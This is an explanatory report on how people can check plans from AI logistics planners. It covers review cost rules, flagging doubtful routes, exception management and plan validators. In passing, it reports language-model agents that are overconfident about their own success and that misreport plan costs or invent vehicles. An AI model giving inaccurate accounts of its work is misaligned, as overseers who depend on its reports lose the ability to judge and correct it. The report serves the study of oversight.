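# Human oversight of AI logistics plans: when and how a user can check them

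## What an AI logistics planner produces and what a check requires

Logistics planning means deciding how goods, vehicles and staff will move, such as which van visits which customers, what goes on which truck, how much stock a shop orders and who works on Saturday. Software now makes or drafts many of these decisions and passes the result to a person for approval. That person usually knows the depot or shop floor well but has never studied optimisation, the mathematics of finding the best choice among very many. They can sometimes catch a serious mistake, but in other cases their approval is a formality and they would accept almost any plan.

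In this report, "planner" means the software that produces a plan, "dispatcher" or "human planner" means a person who plans, and "reviewer" means whoever has to check a plan. A plan is a set of linked decisions, which makes it hard to check. For example, moving just one parcel from van 12 to van 13 can make van 13 late at every later stop and push its driver past the legal limit on hours.

### Routes, loads, orders, shifts and repairs

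A route plan sets which vehicle serves which customers, and in what order. A load plan assigns items to vehicles or containers within weight and volume limits. A stock order sets how much of each product a shop or warehouse buys and when, and a shift schedule assigns named employees to hours. Route plans have the longest research history of the four. *Vehicle Routing Problem Meets Large Language Models* (Xiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) traces the vehicle routing problem to Dantzig and Ramser in 1959.

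Repairs change a plan already under way, for example because a road has closed or a supplier has sent half of what it promised. Mills (2026), in *Newsweek webinar*, describes a common reason for repairs, the allocation shortage, in which there is too little stock to fill every order as planned. Resolving it takes detailed knowledge of delivery commitments, the stock on hand and what happens if a particular shipment goes out late.

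### From order data to a van on the road

In a hypothetical example, a parcel depot's planner issues 200 van routes at five every morning. One dispatcher has two hours to approve or change them before the vans leave at seven.

The planner starts from data on last night's orders, addresses, parcel weights, working vans and the drivers' remaining hours. It also needs figures that nobody can know yet, such as the traffic at half past eight or the minutes a driver will spend at each door, so a forecasting model estimates them from past days. The planner also needs constraints, which are the conditions a plan must satisfy, and an objective, which is the quantity to minimize or maximize. At the depot, the objective is total driving cost.

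Xiu and colleagues give the simplest version of the mathematics. In it, c(i,j) is the cost of driving from stop i to stop j, and x(i,j) is 1 if a van drives that leg and 0 otherwise. The planner looks for the legs that minimize the sum of c(i,j) × x(i,j). One constraint is that a van must arrive at each customer exactly once and leave exactly once. Another is that if a group of customers has total demand q and each van holds Q, at least q/Q vans, rounded up, must serve the group. For example, customers with 2,500 kg of parcels between them need at least three vans that carry 1,000 kg each. A real depot adds time windows, driver hours and charging stops for electric vans, among other constraints.

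A program called a solver then searches for a plan. It cannot try every possible plan, because a single van can visit 25 stops in about 1.6 × 10²⁵ different orders, and the depot has 200 vans. Once the solver stops, the planner issues the routes, the dispatcher releases them, the drivers drive them, and the day's actual times become data for later forecasts.

A plan is feasible when it satisfies every stated constraint, given the data the planner had. Both qualifications matter to a reviewer, because a feasible plan can still be unworkable. For example, if nobody has told the planner that a street market closes the high street on Thursdays, the plan can route a van along it that day.

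### What goes wrong depends on the software

Conventional optimisation software rarely miscalculates. Exact solvers can prove that a plan is the best possible, or prove a limit on how far it falls short, but Xiu and colleagues explain that the solvers' computing time rises steeply with the size of the problem. Larger operations therefore tend to use heuristics, search rules that find good feasible plans quickly but don't guarantee how good they are. With either method, the likely fault is that the software correctly solves the wrong problem because someone made a mistake when turning the company's rules into mathematics. Xiu and colleagues list the ways this happens: a constraint points in the wrong direction, a range leaves something out, a variable stands for the wrong thing, or a formula doesn't match the business rule.

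The planner's objective can also be wrong. *Why Supply Chains Still Need Humans in the AI Era*, by Hosseini Dolatabad, gives an example from fast fashion based on research by Long and Nasiry. Firms that respond faster to demand may have fewer unsold garments in the shops but more wasted fabric and half-finished stock earlier in the supply chain. Software that minimises unsold garments would count this result as a success because its objective leaves out the extra waste.

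Learned forecasting models fail differently because they extrapolate from past data. Hosseini Dolatabad points out that even very accurate ones can fail when conditions change in ways the data did not reflect. A solver uses the forecast as a fixed input, so if the forecast allows four minutes a stop and the true figure this week is six, a van with 25 stops finishes 50 minutes late, even though the plan met every constraint and nothing in it looked odd. Some planners also use learned models to build the routes themselves. Xiu and colleagues report that these models still struggle to guarantee feasibility and to handle unfamiliar combinations of constraints or problems larger than those they trained on.

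The newest type is the language-model agent, a program built around a model like those behind chatbots. It takes instructions in ordinary language, calls other software and can act on the result. The plan's reliability depends heavily on whether the language model writes it or passes the problem to a solver. *Reinforcement Learning Enhanced LLM Agents for Complex Vehicle Routing Problems* (2026) notes that models that write routes directly often struggle to produce valid ones for large problems, and proposes agents that write programs for a solver instead.

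The clearest measurements of direct planning come from Tso, Schmittou and colleagues (2026), in *ConstraintBench*. They gave six leading models of the time 200 fully specified problems, 20 in each of ten areas. Each model had one attempt and no solver. A checking program then tested every constraint and recalculated the cost. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, produced a feasible plan for 65% of the problems. Results for the tasks closest to logistics varied enormously:

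| Task | Feasible plans, average of six models | Feasible plans, best model | Feasible and within 0.1% of the optimum, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling orders from stock | 79.2% | 90% | 10.8% |
| Shift scheduling | 70.8% | 85% | 42.5% |
| Vehicle routing | 41.7% | 80% | 0% |
| Packing items into bins | 26.7% | 70% | 14.2% |
| Assigning crew hours to tasks | 0.8% | 5% | 0% |

Plans that satisfied the constraints were usually decent, averaging 89 to 96% of the optimal value, depending on the model. The typical mistakes were misread durations and invented entities, such as a delivery assigned to a van that does not exist. These figures date from February 2026 and newer models have replaced all six, so they are a poor guide to the failure rate of a product on sale in December. They are also of little use for judging an agent that does call a solver. Xiu and colleagues find that the most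 reliable systems combine the language model with solvers, rule checkers or libraries of templates. This removes many impossible plans but brings back the old translation problem, because the language model now turns the company's rules into constraints and can drop one.

### What reviewers know

The people who check these plans include dispatchers, store managers, drivers who must decide whether to follow a route, and school officials who approve bus routes. They often have private information, meaning relevant knowledge that nobody gave the planner. In Hosseini Dolatabad's example of shop rotas, a store manager may know which employees work well together, who tends not to turn up and when the shop gets unusually busy, and the changes managers make using this knowledge often improve results. Similarly, a driver may know that a loading bay stays blocked until nine, and a school official may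 know which crossing a seven-year-old cannot manage alone.

Software companies say much the same. Gieger and Metzger (2026), in *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience*, write that dispatchers and shift managers have knowledge that may never have been documented. Metzger is an executive at SAP, which sells supply chain software. Duncan Angove, chief executive of the software company Blue Yonder, told Mills that "operational truth is often hidden inside tacit workflows and tribal knowledge". Both companies say their products will capture this knowledge, so they have a reason to emphasize it. The claim is still plausible, and the field studies of human changes to plans give a better idea of how much of this knowledge there is than the executives' statements do.

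A dispatcher can use local knowledge to see that a tall van will not fit under the railway bridge, but not to tell, by looking at 200 routes, that a different set would have cost 8% less.

### The conditions for a meaningful check

A check is meaningful when it can detect a consequential fault in time and the person checking can change the outcome. That person needs access to the relevant information, the competence to use it, enough time, the authority to act and a reason to make the effort.

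This list draws most on *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* by Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), who wrote with the European Union's AI Act in view. They take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that it does so only if the person has four things: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. Epistemic access is knowing enough about the situation, the available actions and their consequences. Self-control is the ability to choose an action and carry it through, which includes being able to keep paying attention. Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk. Authority in this list corresponds to causal power, and information and competence together make up epistemic access. Time is not a separate condition in their scheme, but it should be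 one in logistics, because vans leave on schedule even if the user hasn't finished reading the plan.

The obvious problem at the hypothetical depot is time. Checking 200 routes in two hours allows 36 seconds per route, with no breaks and no time to fix problems. A dispatcher who finds ten bad routes and spends five minutes on each has 70 minutes for the other 190, or about 22 seconds per route.

A user can lack authority over a plan even when there is a button to reject it. Sterz and colleagues call options that have no real effect "pseudo-options". Their examples are a stop button that does not work and a workplace where others ignore the person's actions by default. A dispatcher's option to reject a route is also a pseudo-option if the solver returns the same route a minute later.

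Lapses of attention are harder to notice. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough independent checking, also makes overseers less attentive. They can lose competence over the years too. The *2026 Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Smart Manufacturing* (2026) lists loss of skill through reliance on "black-box" analysis among the risks of automating supply chains.

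Even a conscientious employee may lack a reason to use the check. Hosseini Dolatabad, citing research discussed by Cohen and colleagues, describes workers who follow the software because disagreeing with it feels professionally risky. A dispatcher who is blamed for every override that goes badly, but never for leaving a bad route alone, has good reason to approve everything. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study based on design workshops, connects the four conditions to how employers arrange jobs. It acknowledges that designers cannot stop people with bad or conflicting motives, but suggests that motivating work makes good intentions more likely.

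Sterz and colleagues argue from philosophy, psychology and law, without running an experiment, and acknowledge that the evidence on human oversight is mixed. Critics have found little evidence that people and software together decide better than either alone. But Sterz and colleagues cite cases in which operators caught the errors of automated systems. They also cite promising experiments in which the software offers a short set of answers that very probably contains the right one, and a person picks from the set. Restricting the choice in this way made the joint decisions more accurate on certain tasks.

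### Before, during and after

A person can check a plan before, during or after execution, and a fault that is hidden at one stage may be obvious at another. Approval happens before execution, which at the depot means between five and seven. Intervention happens while the plan runs. For example, when a van is an hour behind at eleven, the dispatcher gives its last six stops to another driver. Audit happens afterwards, when someone compares what the planner predicted with what happened.

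A dispatcher is unlikely to notice at half past five that the forecast allowed four minutes a stop when stops actually took six, because every route looks reasonable. By mid-morning the dispatcher can see the error from the delays, but the remaining remedies are few and expensive. An audit of a month's stops would measure the error exactly and let someone correct the forecast, though only later customers would benefit. By contrast, a route under a bridge too low for the vehicle takes almost no effort to fix before departure, and an audit would find the problem only after the damage was done.

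Sterz and colleagues count reversing faulty decisions as a form of oversight, but this works only when the company can still undo the decision. A dispatcher can call a van back at some cost, but the company may be unable to cancel a purchase order once the supplier has shipped the goods.

### How much companies let the software do

*Study Finds AI Likely to Make More Than 25% of Warehouse Operational Decisions* (2026), published in Maritime Logistics Professional, gives the most detailed recent figures. They come from a survey of nearly 2,000 supply chain and warehousing professionals in 21 countries by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Center for Transportation & Logistics and Mecalux, a company that sells warehouse systems. In 51% of the uses of AI agents that respondents described, the agent could move inventory without human approval, and in 42% it could correct data without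 approval. Only 22% allowed it to make commitments to customers this way, and 12% to make financial decisions. In the most common arrangement, called "human-on-the-loop", the software acts within set limits while employees watch and can step in.

In the same survey, 56% of organisations were using agents at large scale or in full integration. By contrast, Gartner (2026), a research firm, surveyed 140 senior supply chain leaders in November 2025 and found only 17% immediately redesigning their processes around AI. Its analyst said that even among successful adopters, few had "truly embedded AI into their core operations". The surveys were a year apart in a period of fast change, and running an agent widely in a warehouse is easier than rebuilding a company around it. Still, about three in four of the applications in the warehouse survey had been at their current stage for less than a year,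 so these permissions are based on little experience.

Companies make larger claims. C.H. Robinson, an American freight broker, says that it runs hundreds of agents and that they answer a price request in 31 seconds, compared with 20 minutes for a specialist, according to Kahn (2026) in *Logistics company C.H. Robinson achieved a 45% productivity gain with AI agents*. By October the company had extended them to ocean freight, air freight and customs work, and Indian Transport & Logistics' *C.H. Robinson deploys AI agents to accelerate global freight routing* (2026) reports over 80,000 quotes for more than 3,600 customers. These quotes are prices rather than plans, and their speed doesn't show how many were wrong. *Supply chain agents replace apps as Blue Yonder rethinks work* (Wilson, 2026) reports that Blue Yonder describes a design that removes steps the system "no longer needs a person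 to confirm". In this design, people set objectives and limits and manage the agents. The delivery company DHL expects agents to reroute shipments and adjust transport capacity in real time, according to MHW Magazine's *Logistics enters new AI era as systems begin acting autonomously*. This is a forecast, and DHL also calls for human oversight.

Gartner (2026) was more cautious in March, saying that full automation should for now be limited to low-risk decisions because the technology is immature and the data patchy, though it also forecast that 60% of supply chain disruptions will be resolved without human intervention by 2031. Gieger and Metzger add that a badly governed system makes its wrong decisions faster and at larger scale, and that companies with similar data and software could all rush to the same suppliers or trucks at once. With a human on the loop, the invented depot would release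 all 200 routes at seven without anyone's approval, and the dispatcher would spend the morning watching for vans in trouble.

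## Choosing which decisions a person should review

A careful check of one route at the invented depot might take ten minutes, including fixing any errors. At that rate, one dispatcher can check 12 of the 200 routes between five and seven o'clock, before the vans leave, and the other 188 go out unchecked. Checking all 200 as carefully would take more than 33 hours of work, or 17 dispatchers working those two hours. A single dispatcher who checked every route would have 36 seconds for each. If nobody decides which routes to check carefully, the dispatcher will probably start at the top of the list and stop when the two hours are up.

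### When a review pays for itself

Suppose a route has a fault with probability p. The dispatcher notices the fault with probability d, the detection rate, and catching it saves the company an amount L. If the route is sound, which has probability 1 − p, the dispatcher may still change it needlessly. The chance of that is f, the false-alarm rate, and each needless override costs h, for example in extra driving. The review itself costs c either way. On average a review therefore gains p·d·L and costs c + (1 − p)·f·h, so it pays when

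p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·h

Solving for p gives the break-even fault rate, (c + f·h) / (d·L + f·h).

In this made-up example, a dispatcher costs €36 an hour and takes ten minutes to check a route, so each check costs €6. The dispatcher catches 65% of faults, saving €2,000 each time, but also makes a needless change to 5% of sound routes, at €40 each. Checking is worth the money if the share of routes with a fault is above 8/1,302, which is about 0.6%, or one route in 163. To measure its dispatchers' actual rates of caught faults and needless changes, a company needs test plans whose faults it already knows.

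A simpler version of this rule comes from factory inspection. Michel Baudin's blog (2017) gives the form that W. Edwards Deming, a writer on quality control, published in 1986. The factory divides the cost of inspecting one piece by the cost of accepting a defective one, then inspects every piece if the share of defective pieces is higher than this ratio and none if it is lower. Deming's rule leaves out the inspector's mistakes. For the depot, his ratio is 6/2,000, or 0.3%. Allowing for a dispatcher who misses some faults and changes some good routes doubles the fault rate at which reviewing is worth its cost.

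The answer depends heavily on L. If a typical fault costs €100 instead of €2,000, the break-even rate rises from 0.6% to 12%.

The rule also assumes there is time for the review. If 2% of routes are faulty, each ten-minute check is worth about €18 after costs, and the depot would gain by hiring the other 16 dispatchers. With only one dispatcher, it should give the 12 slots to the routes with the greatest expected loss. For example, a route with a 1% chance of a €10,000 fault has an expected loss of €100, so it should be checked before a route with a 4% chance of a €500 fault, where the expected loss is €20.

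### Reading everything or reading a sample

The table compares four policies on a day when four of the 200 routes are faulty. It assumes that a 36-second look catches 10% of faults, that flags put two of the four faulty routes among the 12 the dispatcher reads, and that the other figures are the same as above.

| Policy | Routes read | Faults caught per day | Net gain per day | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
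| Review everything, 36 seconds each | 200 | 0.4 | €336 | Faults that a glance won't show |
| Random sample, ten minutes each | 12 | 0.16 | €216 | Most faults of every kind |
| Flagged exceptions, ten minutes each | 12 | 1.3 | €2,508 | Faults in routes that look normal |
| Automatic release | 0 | 0 | €0 | Everything, until it shows on the road |

The flags do much better than a random sample here, but only because of the assumption about how good they are. Flags no better than chance would do exactly as well as one.

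In some systems, a person reviews every decision. *Flowr* (2026) describes AI agents that order stock for supermarket chains. One agent drafts each purchase order from stock levels, forecasts and supplier terms. It then sends the draft to a human for approval and, at the same time, to a second agent that transmits it to the supplier. Unless the second agent waits for approval, the supplier may already have the order when the human reviews it.

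At the depot, skimming every route catches more faults than the random sample as long as a glance detects more than about 4% of them. But some faults take work to find. *Flight-Based Control Allocation* (de Rooij, Tisza and Borst, 2024) points out that an air traffic controller may need at least as long to judge whether a computer's solution is workable as to solve the problem from scratch. In 36 seconds a dispatcher can see that a route has 60 stops instead of 25, but can't work through its time windows. Attention also drops over a long run of sound routes. And with a 5% false-alarm rate, the dispatcher makes about ten needless changes a day, at a cost of €392.

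A random sample is a poor way to catch faults. Each faulty route has a 6% chance of being in the sample and then a 65% chance of being detected, so the dispatcher finds one about every six working days. The sample is more useful for estimating p, which the review rule needs, without assuming where the faults are. By a common statistical rule of thumb, if n checks find nothing, the true rate is probably below 3/n. A dispatcher who misses 35% of faults would need about 750 checks that find nothing to show that the fault rate is under the 0.6% break-even point, which would take three months at 12 checks a day.

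### Where flags come from

The obvious way to flag routes for review is to use the planner's own confidence scores. The scores rank routes well if faulty routes tend to score lower than sound ones, and they are well calibrated if, for example, 98% of the routes rated 98% likely to be sound are sound. The dispatcher needs only good ranking to pick the 12 most doubtful routes, but the company also needs good calibration to release a route unread because its fault rate is below 0.6%. If the planner rates routes 99.8% likely to be sound when only 98% are, the company will release routes unread that were worth checking.

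Language-model agents can be very badly calibrated. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted 77% but succeeded only 22% of the time. Predictions made before the task tended to separate successes from failures better than those made in a review afterwards, although the difference was not always significant. Calibration was best when the prompt told the agent to look for bugs. A buyer could ask a vendor to try this, since it takes little effort.

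A model's internal activity may be a better guide to which decisions need review than its stated confidence. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) used a model's internal activity as it chose its actions to predict whether an agent would succeed. On three sets of programming and database tasks, this worked better than methods that used only the model's output. The models were small, and the tasks were unrelated to logistics. A depot that rents its planner usually can't see inside the model, so the vendor would have to build the system that flags decisions for review.

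Conventional solvers often report an optimality gap, the proven limit on how far the plan's cost can be above the lowest possible cost. The proof applies only to the problem as somebody entered it, so the gap is not a confidence score, though it is easy to mistake for one. A plan with a gap of zero can still include a route through the Thursday street market if nobody entered the market into the problem.

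Confidence scores are least reliable on unfamiliar cases. A learned planner bases both its routes and its confidence scores on past data, so when today looks unlike the past, the route can get worse while the score stays high. The drop in route quality varies a lot between models. *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) tested several on evenly scattered customers and on clustered ones. For an older model, AM, the gap from a reference solution grew from 22% to 75%. For a newer one, LEHD, it grew from 3.3% to 6.7%. *RRNCO* (2025) reports an even smaller rise for its own model, from 3.7% to 4.3% on unfamiliar clusters. *Keep Rehearsing and Refining* (2026), however, says the performance of learned solvers on unfamiliar tasks "degrades sharply".

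None of these comparisons tested a confidence score, so they show only where a score is likely to mislead. They also suggest a way to flag routes without a score. A system could compare today's inputs with the model's training data and send a person any route with far more stops or much tighter clusters than the routes in that data.

Another simple method is to flag large changes from yesterday. This is good at catching typing errors, such as an order for 1,000 cases from a shop that normally takes 100, but it misses faults that were also present yesterday, such as a forecast that has underestimated each stop by two minutes for a month. It would also flag many legitimate changes in the week before Christmas.

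Air traffic researchers have tried flagging complex cases instead. *Developing a complexity-based flight allocator for a shared human-automation air traffic control* describes a program that sorts incoming aircraft mainly by their predicted number of interactions with other aircraft. It assigns simple flights to software and complex ones to a controller. This criterion seems reasonable. *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (2025), a doctoral thesis from Delft, found that controllers reliably identified the flights at either end of the scale, despite individual differences, and that possible interactions with other flights accounted for most of the complexity. At a depot, the complex routes would be those whose vans share a loading bay or charging point with others.

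### When people see only the exceptions

Frederick Taylor recommended in 1911 that managers receive summaries with only the exceptions pointed out. In the 1990s the aviation industry wanted to apply this idea to air traffic control. Under a proposal called free flight, pilots would choose their own routes and keep their own distance from each other, and controllers would step in only when something went wrong. Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, tried this with four working controllers, a flight dispatcher and a pilot.

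They gave the group a set of future rules, a picture of a future radar screen and an incident to solve together. Two streams of traffic were crossing when one aircraft lost its radio and stopped reporting its altitude, just after announcing a climb. Nobody could tell where it was going. One controller proposed taking control of all incoming aircraft and spacing them five miles apart, but another replied that it would be "a mad scramble". The controllers considered making every pilot announce each manoeuvre in advance, but that would have sent them more messages than they could handle. Controlling only the nearest aircraft would have left controlled and uncontrolled traffic in the same airspace, which could have been worse than doing nothing. A general warning to pilots wasn't much use because nobody knew what to warn them about. The controllers agreed on none of these options and effectively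 left the pilots to resolve the situation themselves.

Dekker and Woods call this a double bind. If controllers step in early, they have little evidence to justify the disruption and must restrict many aircraft because they don't yet know which ones matter. If they wait for the evidence, they may have no time left to use it. An automatic alarm doesn't solve the problem, because somebody still has to choose the threshold, and Dekker and Woods say people typically choose one that triggers the alarm too early or too late. Experience may not help much. After a near miss, controllers start stepping in earlier, but stepping in early removes the evidence of whether it was needed, so they can drift back to waiting.

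This exploratory study used six people, still pictures and an imaginary system, so it can't show how often exception management fails. The group couldn't agree even without a hard time limit, so time pressure is unlikely to explain the result.

Alarms are easier to time before the vans leave, because a dispatcher can hold a doubtful van at the depot for ten minutes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) notes that aircraft in flight, by contrast, "cannot be parked or paused". Alarms are harder to time once the vans are out. An alarm set for 15 minutes late will sound for many vans that would have caught up anyway, but one set for 60 minutes may sound when no nearby driver has enough hours left to take over the stops.

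Dekker and Woods also distinguish anomalies, which depart from expectations, from exceptions, where whoever is dealing with the problem is not coping. A van that is 20 minutes behind is an anomaly, and becomes an exception only if the driver can't make up the time. A lateness alarm goes off in both cases. They recommend that software continuously show how difficult it is to stay on target, so that a person can look into the problem before it becomes urgent. At the depot, the planner could show how many spare minutes each route has left.

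Reviewing only exceptions also limits what a company can learn. *GraphFC* (2023) describes how customs administrations with few inspectors rank import declarations by suspicion and inspect the most suspicious first. They never find out whether most of the other shipments were declared honestly. In *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) studied the same problem in insurance. An insurer uses a model to predict which claims are fraudulent, investigates the claims with the highest predictions, and updates the model with the results. If the model wrongly rates some type of claim as safe, nobody investigates that type and the error goes uncorrected.

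In simulations by Revelas and colleagues, always choosing the claims most likely to be fraudulent could stop the model from ever learning the true pattern, however many claims the investigators checked. The model appeared to learn it when the insurer chose claims at random in proportion to their predicted risk, so that a claim with an 8% risk was four times as likely to be picked as one with a 2% risk. The researchers conjecture the general conditions for this but do not prove them. As a precaution, the depot could still give nine of its 12 slots to the strongest flags and fill the other three at random in proportion to predicted risk, though it would catch slightly fewer faults today.

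### Predicting where a person will help

A company can also predict which decisions a person would improve, instead of trying to identify the faulty ones. Imdahl, Schmidt and Hoberg (2025), in *Targeted Automation and Sustaining Human-AI Learning*, did this with four years of purchase orders from a large maker of materials-handling equipment. Software recommended each order, and human planners could change it. In *Human-AI Interaction in Supply Chain Decision-Making*, a talk on an earlier version of the research, Imdahl (2023) said that the planners adjusted only 3.5% of the recommendations and that some of the adjustments made things worse.

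In terms of the review rule, this method directly estimates p·d, the chance that an order has a fault and that the person catches it, which is the right quantity for deciding how to spend that person's time. But if human planners always overlook a certain kind of fault, orders with that fault look fine in the training data, and the model will learn to release them.

The company then needs a cut-off for which orders a person reviews. In Imdahl's version, an improvement is worth v, a review that brings no improvement costs s, and every reviewed order costs c in the person's time. Reviewing more orders is worthwhile until the next ones include (v − c)/(s + c) orders that a person wouldn't improve for every one that they would. If v is €100 and the two costs are €5 each, the ratio is 9.5, so a person should see any order with at least a 9.5% chance of improvement. The 2025 paper also counts the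 value of learning, because when the software releases an order by itself, the model gets no example of what a person would have done. It treats the choice much like the newsvendor problem, a textbook exercise about how many newspapers to stock when both leftovers and shortages cost money.

With this method, the company could automate around 84% of the recommendations and keep three times as many of the human planners' improvements as it would by automating the same number at random. Random automation would keep only about 16% of the improvements, so the method would keep roughly half. That is a good result, but the company would still lose the other half. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how much those improvements were worth.

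Most of the remaining orders didn't need a person either. In the earlier version, which automated more than 70% of orders, planners changed 5.9% of the rest, and 47% of those changes were improvements. They therefore improved about 28 of every 1,000 orders sent to them.

The models also stayed accurate over time, even though automation left them with less data and the orders changed greatly. This result is more encouraging than the insurance simulations, but it comes from a single company, which took learning into account from the start when setting its cut-off.

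### Releasing what the company can undo

L in the review rule is the amount saved by catching a fault at the review instead of later, so it is small whenever the company can cheaply undo a mistake. If the planner sends a van to the wrong loading bay and moving it costs €20, L is at most €20, and the break-even fault rate rises to 53%. The software should release decisions like this without review. Companies already seem to divide decisions in roughly this way. In the warehouse survey by MIT and Mecalux, AI agents could move inventory without approval far more often than they could make financial decisions.

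A decision is only reversible in practice if someone notices the mistake while there is still time to fix it. A parcel on the wrong van is easy to move at six in the morning, but if nobody notices until the customer rings in the afternoon, it may be too late to fix the mistake. Before letting a type of decision go out without review, a company should ask how long such decisions can be undone and who would notice an error in that time.

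Dekker and Woods reproduce a ten-level scale of automation, based on work by Sheridan, that includes two useful options. The software can act and then inform the person, which suits decisions that stay reversible for a while. Or it can give the person a limited time to veto an action before taking it, which suits decisions that are harder to undo. A veto period helps only if the person has time to use it. If the depot's 200 routes go out at seven unless the dispatcher objects, and the dispatcher has time to consider only 12, the other 188 go out without review.

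Small faults can also share a cause. If a low forecast costs each route €25 in overtime, no single route is worth ten minutes of checking, but the depot loses €5,000 that day. One ten-minute check of the forecast could save most of that money. The dispatcher should probably use some of the 12 slots to check inputs that all the routes share.

Decisions released without review can still interfere with the ones people handle. De Rooij and colleagues gave six air traffic controllers a 90-minute simulation in which each flight belonged entirely to either the controller or the software. The controllers could move flights between the two, and most of them largely ignored the suggested split. They kept manual control for only 23% of total flight time but issued 51% of the instructions, often taking a flight back for under a minute. All six said they paid less attention to the automated flights, even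 though they knew they were still responsible for them. One controller had not seen an automated flight coming out of "a sea of blue aircraft" and was surprised by an alert that it conflicted with a manual flight. A dispatcher who moves a parcel from a checked route to a released one can cause a similar conflict, so the released route needs a check as well.

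## Checking that a plan can be carried out

Feasibility is the easiest property of a plan to check, because a person or a program can test each constraint separately and reject the plan after finding one violation. If van 12 carries 1,040 kg and its limit is 1,000 kg, the plan fails whatever the van's driving time. Confirming that a plan is feasible takes longer, because the checker has to test every constraint. Software can do this for all 200 of the depot's routes, including the 188 that the dispatcher has no time to read.

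Checking a plan also takes far less work than making one. The solver has to search a huge number of possible orders of visits, while the checker follows only the order in the plan. *Inferring Robot Task Plans from Human Team Meetings* (2013) describes software that works out a team's plan from its discussion. The software can test many candidate plans because validating a plan often takes much less computation than generating a valid one.

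### One van by hand

Suppose van 12 delivers in a dense part of town and has 62 stops, far more than the usual 25. The planner allows 4 minutes a stop and 190 minutes of driving, including the trip back, and the driver takes a 45-minute break. The day lasts 62 × 4 + 190 + 45 = 483 minutes, which is 27 minutes under the 510-minute limit. If each stop takes 5 minutes instead, the day lasts 310 + 190 + 45 = 545 minutes, which is 35 minutes over the limit.

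The route leaves little room for delay. Its 27 spare minutes come to about 26 seconds for each of the 62 stops, so it breaks the limit if stops average more than 4 minutes 26 seconds. A feasibility check takes input data as given, so it does not test whether 4 minutes per stop is realistic.

A plan that ignores the time spent at stops can look far better than it is. *Routing in Line Networks with Handling Times* (2026) gives an example from parcel transport, in which a routing plan respected the vehicles' physical capacity but ignored the time needed to handle parcels. When handling was included, it took up 1,333 of one transport line's 1,440 available time units, leaving enough time to move about 146 units of freight along a leg where the plan had put 536.

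To tell whether van 12 meets its customers' time windows, the checker has to work out the arrival time at every stop in turn, because the total of 483 minutes doesn't include arrival times. It takes the arrival time at one stop, or the opening time if the van gets there early, and adds the minutes at the door and the drive to the next stop. Suppose the van leaves at seven and its driving time is spread evenly between stops. It reaches stop 41, a pharmacy that accepts deliveries until noon, at 11:44. If the driver takes the break before that stop, the van arrives at 12:29 and misses the window, although the day still lasts 483 minutes.

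### Six checks, and who does them

| Check | What software compares | What a person may know |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Total weight and volume with the van's limits | Awkward items that won't fit together |
| Time windows | Arrival time at each stop with the customer's hours | A shop that really closes for lunch |
| Hours | Driving, stops and breaks with the driver's limit | A driver who has to leave early today |
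| Order of visits | The place of each collection with that of its delivery | Items that block others because of how the van is loaded |
| Vehicle access | The van's height, length and weight with road limits | A street market, roadworks or a blocked bay |
| Nothing omitted or duplicated | The order list with the stops on all routes | An order that came in by phone |

Software should make the comparisons in the middle column, because a dispatcher with 36 seconds per route can't calculate 62 arrival times and a program can. The dispatcher's role is to supply facts that are missing from the data, ideally by entering them so that the software checks plans against them from then on. The limit on hours needs particular care because the law may define which minutes count.

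The last check matters more than it seems to, because a plan can pass the other five by leaving out a customer, which makes the van lighter and the driver's day shorter.

### How a plan validator works

A plan validator is a separate program that checks whether a finished plan solves a given problem. The best-known one in research, VAL, reads problems written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard notation for starting conditions, possible actions and goals.

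In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) give the example of a truck that must take a package from Paris to London. The plan is to load the package, drive to London and unload. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) explains how VAL would check it. VAL runs the plan one action at a time and tests whether each action's conditions hold. Loading requires the truck and the package to be in the same city. Both are in Paris, so VAL records the package as on board and moves on to the drive. After the last action, it compares the result with the goal. If the plan had the truck drive before loading, VAL would return an error at the loading step, because the truck would be in London and the package still in Paris.

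The validator should do its own arithmetic, because a language model can misreport a plan's total cost. The validator that Tso and colleagues used ignored the total that the model reported. GPT-5.2-pro got the total wrong on 22 of 200 problems, and once gave a figure 2.3 times the true one.

People can trust a validator more than a planner mainly because it should be a much simpler program, which makes it easier to inspect. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022) makes this argument and presents a validator with a mathematical proof of its correctness. It also warns that ambiguities in planning languages can lead people to disagree about what counts as a correct plan. The depot has the same problem with "deliver by noon". A van that arrives at 11:58 for a four-minute stop is on time if the customer means that the van must arrive by noon, but late if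 the goods must be inside by then.

### Checking every way the day could go

A validator follows one timeline, in which every stop on van 12's route takes exactly four minutes. Model checking is a method from hardware and software engineering that tests a rule in every situation the model allows. Engineers usually write the rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time. For example:

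- In plain words: at every moment of the route, the driver has been at work for no more than 510 minutes.
- In temporal logic: G (minutes ≤ 510)

The G stands for "globally" and means "at every moment". Two other common operators are F, for something that must happen at some point in the future, and U, for "until".

For van 12, a model check could go like this:

1. Someone describes the possible days. Here, each stop takes either four or five minutes, and everything else is fixed.
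2. The model checker starts at the depot and follows both possibilities at every stop. There are about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ different timelines, but it can merge those that lead to the same situation. Only 2,016 combinations of stops completed and slow stops so far remain.
3. It tests the rule in each of these situations.
4. If the rule fails anywhere, it returns a timeline that leads there. For van 12 this is any day with 28 slow stops, which lasts 511 minutes.

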